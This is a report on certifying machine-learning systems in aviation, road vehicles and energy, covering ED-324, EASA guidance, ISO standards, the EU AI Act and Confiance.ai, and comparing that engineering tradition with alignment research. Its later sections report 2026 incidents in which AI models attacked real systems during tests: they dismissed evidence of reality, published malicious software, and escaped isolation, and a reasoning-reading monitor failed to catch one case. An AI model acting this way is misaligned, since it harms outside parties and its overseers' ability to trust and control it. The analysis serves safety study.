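The aviation industry still lacks a final standard for systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, formed a joint committee with the American body SAE International in 2019. Their document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to guide the development of these systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open to public comment in August 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed the document as still a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

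EASA's rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

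EASA (2026) describes three levels of automation above simple information processing. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. The first proposal covers assistance and cooperation, but not Level 3. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3, but the Level 3 guidance is exploratory (EASA, 2026). On a drone, ACAS Xu could fall under Level 2 or Level 3, depending on whether a remote pilot can intervene.

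The agency wants evidence from the whole life of a learned component. Developers have to show that their data represent the operational design domain, set a measurable limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, and show that its behaviour stays stable at the edges of the domain. Engineers call this process "W-shaped" because it adds a cycle of designing, training and verifying a model to the traditional V, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests.

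Fateh Kaakai, who co-developed the weld monitor and co-chairs the EUROCAE group, tells passengers in Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* that they can board an aircraft with AI inside "because a framework is in place". The standard is still a draft and the regulation only a proposal, so this seems premature. The same article acknowledges that airliners' flight controls contain no AI and that EASA does not currently envisage allowing it in the most critical functions. Christensen and colleagues similarly find that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance processes only up to level C, for example to recognise runway signs. A wrong instruction from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic, so such a system would need stricter assurance than level C.

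### Cars: no table to check against

Valeo, a car parts supplier, contributed a system that interprets urban road scenes. Braunschweig and colleagues name the case without giving results, and the programme's slides show it only as an example.

Pedestrian detection is harder to specify than ACAS Xu because no table lists every arrangement of pixels that contains a pedestrian. Terrier explains that formal analysis is still useful for such systems because it can prove that a decision does not change under a defined disturbance, such as a given change in brightness. But as with the smoothing certificates for weld images, the unchanged decision can still be wrong.

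Terrier also suggests using a simulator as the specification. A simulator records where it places each pedestrian in a street, so engineers can in principle prove that a network detects them. The proof would apply only to simulated streets, and someone would still have to show that real streets resemble them closely enough.

Standards for road vehicles divide the problem into parts. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, for instance when a camera system mistakes a reflection for a clear road. Engineers using it look for dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about and try to make the remaining ones rare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including its data and training. It is a publicly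 available specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard.

These documents help a manufacturer organise its evidence, but they do not provide the missing definition of a pedestrian. A supplier such as Valeo has the code and training data that a carmaker buying a smart camera usually lacks, so the supplier would have to produce much of the evidence or let an assessor see them.

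### Energy: a thin record

Energy was one of the programme's intended domains, and Braunschweig had worked on AI in the petroleum industry, but there is little public record of certifying AI in energy systems. None of the five initial cases in the 2022 paper comes from an energy company. The only energy topic that Braunschweig and colleagues discuss at any length is the power AI consumes, another of the five "walls".

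Terrier describes a case in which researchers used formal methods on an AI system that deals with ruptures of the anchor lines of Technip Energies' offshore drilling platforms. They proved that the system met its specification within a defined operating domain and was robust to realistic disturbances of its input data. This work goes beyond the weld tests because the team had a specification to check against. Terrier gives no figures and does not report that any authority certified the system. He also presents the work as part of research at his own institute, the CEA, so it is weak evidence of Braunschweig's views on energy.

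An anchor line is also a fairly favourable example, since physics limits how a platform can move. A network that helps run an electricity grid would have to handle far more combinations of weather, demand and equipment faults.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply in any of the three sectors. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the provisions that did take effect on 2 December 2026 as new prohibitions and transparency duties for older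 systems that generate synthetic content.

| Sector | How the high-risk requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | EASA writes them into aviation rules | None fixed while EASA's proposal is pending |
| Cars | The Commission takes them into account in future rules on vehicle approval | None fixed |
| Energy | They apply directly to certain safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |

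Aircraft and cars already have their own approval systems, so the Act mostly works through those. Article 108 amends the basic regulation on civil aviation, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The 2024 Act put vehicles in the same section of its product list as aircraft, and most of its requirements do not bind products in that section directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the intelligent transport association ERTICO, therefore seems to oversimplify when it gives vehicle safety components as an example of AI that must comply by 2 August 2028. That date matters more for products to which the Act applies alongside their own safety laws.

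For energy, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in a listed sector is high-risk. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or efficiency does not count. A program that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably qualify, but one that forecasts demand probably would not. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, the classification depends partly on how a company describes its product.

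### What the programme delivered

The programme produced the methods that Braunschweig and colleagues had promised. In March 2024 it presented an end-to-end method and a catalogue of tools, many of them open source. IRT SystemX lists nine groups of components, including data management, evaluation, deployment, robustness, explainability and uncertainty. The partners hoped to make the method a de facto global standard. The programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, says the programme had also contributed to the work on European regulation and standards.

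Besides the gas-bottle and weld cases, IRT SystemX reported a case from Thales, whose system detects objects in aerial images. Thales used the method to check its algorithm, add synthetic images to its training data and monitor performance. IRT SystemX calls these "initial steps" that a company must take before deploying a learned component in a critical system.

None of these accounts reports that an authority certified a system with the programme's methods. The target in the roadmap was high criticality by 2024, but in the weld case a person still made the final inspection. The gap is partly due to missing standards, because an aircraft maker could not follow ED-324 before the committee finished it. Confidentiality may also hide some successes, since outsiders cannot check a partner's internal qualification unless the partner publishes the evidence.

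The programme ended in September 2024. ActuIA reports that the programme's members continued the work through a European Trustworthy AI Foundation, now an association, which maintains and distributes the tools. Other successors include a specialised master's degree, compliance tools from Airbus Protect, deployment services from Sopra Steria and a planned start-up for managing AI components. The members also chose new research topics, including cybersecurity and hybrids of physical models and machine learning.

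The foundation also intends to help create a European scheme for evaluating and labelling AI systems and the organisations that build them. Braunschweig and colleagues had listed such a third-party label among the factors of trust. A label could make buyers more confident, but an aircraft maker would still need EASA's approval.

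## How does his view compare with AI safety work centred on alignment?

Braunschweig does not include alignment in any of his lists of what makes AI trustworthy, but two of his five "walls", human-machine interaction and what he calls the "inhumanity" of AI, concern related problems.

### The five walls

In the abstract of his April 2022 talk, Braunschweig names the walls as trust, energy, safety, human interaction and inhumanity. He writes that any one of them could halt AI's progress and bring a third "AI winter". During the first two, in the 1970s and 1990s, research nearly stopped for lack of money and interest.

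The energy wall concerns the energy and computing power that AI requires. Braunschweig and colleagues cite a 2019 study that compared training one large language network, including the search for its best design, with running five cars for their lifetimes. They also quote a 2020 prediction that limits on computing power would soon put important benchmark milestones out of reach if trends continued.

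The third wall's English name is confusing because the French word *sécurité* can mean safety (protection against accidents) or security (protection against attackers). The wall is listed as "safety" in both the talk abstract and the 2022 paper, but the matching part of the paper is about cyberattacks, such as labels stuck on a stop sign so that a network no longer recognises it. Braunschweig writes "(cyber)Security" in his 2025 slides. The wall is therefore mainly about attackers, and accidents belong largely under trust.

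Human interaction covers dialogue, joint decisions, and sharing tasks or physical space with robots. "Inhumanity" here means not being human. Braunschweig and his two co-authors name three things that people have and AI systems lack: common sense; causal reasoning, such as knowing that umbrellas do not cause rain even though the two appear together; and "System 2" thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought. They write that these issues could completely change the safety of AI but seem to need long-term research, so Confiance.ai left them out.

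### How the forecast has held up

Braunschweig reviewed the walls in his 2025 slides. Under trust, he listed the European AI strategy and many research programmes, but noted that problems remained, including robustness and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. On security, he said the old problems persisted and generative AI had added new ones, such as harmful content. He said interaction had improved because people could now use ordinary language, but he urged caution and pointed to self-driving cars.

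The most interesting entries concern how language models differ from humans. Braunschweig writes that the models "seem to produce causal reasoning (but not like us)" and that they learn common-sense notions, though again not like us.

By late 2026 the third AI winter had not come. AI was advancing faster than in 2022, and models could work alone on difficult tasks for many hours. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because the 2022 paper says AI is likely to crash into the walls "if we don't take precautions". But by Braunschweig's account, serious problems of trust and security remained in 2025, and progress continued anyway, which counts against the claim that any single wall could stop AI. The trust wall seems instead to limit where companies can use AI, since airliners' flight controls still contain no AI.

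The slides do not explain why "not like us" matters. Many users will not care how a model answers causal questions if its answers are correct. A safety engineer has more reason to care, because people can often guess where a colleague's reasoning will fail but may not be able to do the same for a model that reasons differently. The 2022 paper gives the example of a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon after someone added a little noise to the picture, a mistake no person would make. The remark is therefore more useful as a warning about unpredictable errors than as a claim about the limits of what models can do.

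### What he has written about advanced AI

Braunschweig has made no known clear statement of his own on alignment, superintelligence or the risk of human extinction. The closest material is in texts that he coordinated, edited or co-wrote.

Braunschweig coordinated *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a white paper for Inria with contributions from 45 researchers. It uses a quotation from Wikipedia to describe the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. The contributors do not say whether they expect this to happen.

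They then summarise what they call an "interesting answer" by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. By their account, the two argue that researchers should pay only moderate attention to humans losing control of AI, "because this is not critical in a foreseeable future", and more to five near-term risks. One is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows a command literally instead of doing what the person meant. Most alignment researchers would consider this problem part of their field.

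Besides the warnings it takes from Dietterich and Horvitz, the white paper says that making optimisation and performance the only goals of AI systems may be a recipe for "large scale disasters" in which artificial agents manipulate and abuse people. It adds that giving AI norms and values goes far beyond current science, and asks, as an example, whether a robot on its way to buy milk should stop to help someone whose life is in danger.

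*Inteligencia Artificial* (2022), the Spanish translation of the white paper's 2021 edition, repeats these passages. It adds questions about human oversight, including how to make an algorithm's evaluation function match people's values and how to restore human control when a situation goes beyond what people meant to delegate.

Braunschweig also edited *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021) with Malik Ghallab of the French research organisation CNRS. In the introduction, they discuss risks that include bias, manipulation, unemployment and autonomous weapons, but not extinction. They complain that researchers study new techniques far more than their risks, and that fast development leaves too little time for evaluation and regulation. In outlining a chapter on trustworthy AI, they mention methods for producing "provably beneficial" systems. The phrase is weak evidence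 of their own views, because the chapter was co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for his work on alignment.

The abstract of Braunschweig's 2023 article on the five walls describes a totally autonomous and perfect AI as still belonging to science fiction. The publisher supplied the abstract, so the wording may not be his. Even if it is, the remark is about what AI could do at the time and doesn't address what would happen if such a system existed.

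### Misread instructions and wrong objectives

Braunschweig and colleagues refer to alignment most directly in one sentence of the 2022 paper. They mention Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and describe its subject, the compatibility between machines and humans, as one "we treat differently when we talk about the interaction wall".

In discussing that wall, they warn that a machine may misinterpret an ambiguous request and target a friendly vehicle or supply the wrong medicine. Their remedy is better communication through clearer interfaces, explanations, and designs that account for how people think under pressure.

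Russell is concerned with a problem that can remain even when communication works perfectly. He argues that a machine becomes dangerous when it competently pursues an objective that people have specified badly. A scheduling system told to reduce a hospital's waiting times, for example, could interpret the instruction correctly and still cut the average by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. A clearer screen would not help, because the fault is in the objective. Russell proposes that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

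Both approaches therefore cover systems that do what nobody wanted, but they focus on different causes. In the programme's cases, a component typically performs badly, for example because a lens is dirty or the training data lack examples of defective welds. Alignment researchers worry more about a component that does the wrong task well, and they expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable.

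Russell's approach draws on engineering. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he recalls that for most of the field's history AI researchers worked like mechanical or aeronautical engineers, building algorithms for logical and probabilistic reasoning and studying their mathematical properties. "Provably beneficial" AI is an attempt to get a similar mathematical guarantee for a system's objectives.

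### Can anyone list the conditions in advance?

Much of the programme's method depends on an operational design domain (ODD), which engineers use to check the data, test the component and decide when to stop it.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to understand how the component works internally. The monitor for Renault's weld inspection system treated the network as a black box and still detected nearly all the badly lit or blurred images. The approach also gives an assessor clear grounds for rejecting evidence. If the ODD includes night-time operation and the test set has no night images, the evidence is incomplete, whatever the developer thinks of the model.

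The best argument for the alignment approach is that a general-purpose system has no such list. The 2021 edition of Inria's white paper, which Braunschweig coordinated, supports this point. Its contributors write that the set of possible actions is finite even in poker or complex video games, whereas the real world generally involves an infinite number of possible situations. This makes it much harder for a system to generalise from what it has learned. An assistant that writes software, searches the web and operates other programs will meet situations that nobody listed, so its developers need some reason to expect it to behave well in them.

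AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, pose another difficulty because they can sometimes change the conditions in which they work. A weld classifier cannot, for example, turn up the lights or open a network connection.

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 provide a test of both approaches. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Braunschweig's works discussed here predate the incidents, and Anthropic does not refer to him, so the comparison that follows is this report's own interpretation.

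In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products. Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which real systems installed, while describing its surroundings as simulated |
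| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that a company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed an attack on it |
| An internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

An engineer in Braunschweig's tradition would probably start with the internet connection. The tests' stated operating condition was no internet access, but nobody had made sure that it held. The 2022 paper's idea of stopping a system once it leaves its operational design domain (ODD) suggests a simple remedy. Before each run, a program could have tried to reach a public website and cancelled the test if it succeeded. Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

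Anthropic's first explanation was similar. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets they had mistaken for part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

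Anthropic's researchers mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. They also used "resampling", in which they went back to a point in the record of a run, changed the information given to the model and let it continue. This resembles the metamorphic tests of the weld models, except that a weld verdict should stay the same when the picture is slightly blurred, whereas a model's decision to attack should change when it becomes clearer that the target is real. Mythos 5's decision hardly changed until the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. Opus 4.7 did better, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the resampled runs, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

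These results are hard to explain as a configuration error alone. A different configuration would have kept the models away from real targets without changing their tendencies.

Other incidents show the limits of isolation. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a ban on all connections would not have suited the test. They would have needed a narrower rule about which systems the model could access, or a model that respected such limits without a technical barrier.

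The incidents also show why a failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs. But a first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of the records, so most of the models probably had no opportunity to do this kind of harm. When the company recreated a misconfigured test in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

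Alignment researchers do not yet have a reliable way to find such tendencies beforehand. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its researchers could design the right test only after the incidents, once they knew what to look for. Engineers who test weld images have the same problem with disturbances that nobody thought to try.

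The models' written reasoning was not fully reliable evidence either. One kind of monitor that reads this reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A quality manager who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation map could make a similar mistake.

### Safety cases

Evidence from both approaches could be combined in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases. Confiance.ai adopted the assurance case, a broader format that includes safety cases. In the 2022 paper, Braunschweig and colleagues say they aim to produce "justification arguments" for the weld system, which is a similar idea. AI safety researchers have also proposed safety cases for advanced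 models.

A safety case for Anthropic's tests might have started with the claim that running a model without its usual safeguards would not harm outsiders.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from the incidents and later tests |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | False, because of the misconfiguration |
| If it does reach real systems, it will stop | Unreliable: the research model stopped once but usually continued when researchers re-ran the test |
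| If it does not stop, something else will stop it | The usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably in tests |

The first and third claims are familiar engineering, while the second is about alignment. A reviewer who read the case before the tests would have seen that the second claim had little evidence, and could have asked for a check of the connection or for live monitoring.

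The format also makes it possible to use a model whose alignment is uncertain, as long as the other two claims are strong. But the protections have to fail independently, as with the backup for a neural network in an aircraft. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of what it is doing is not fully independent of the model. A block on outside connections is harder for the model to influence through what it says, but a capable model may still find a flaw in it.
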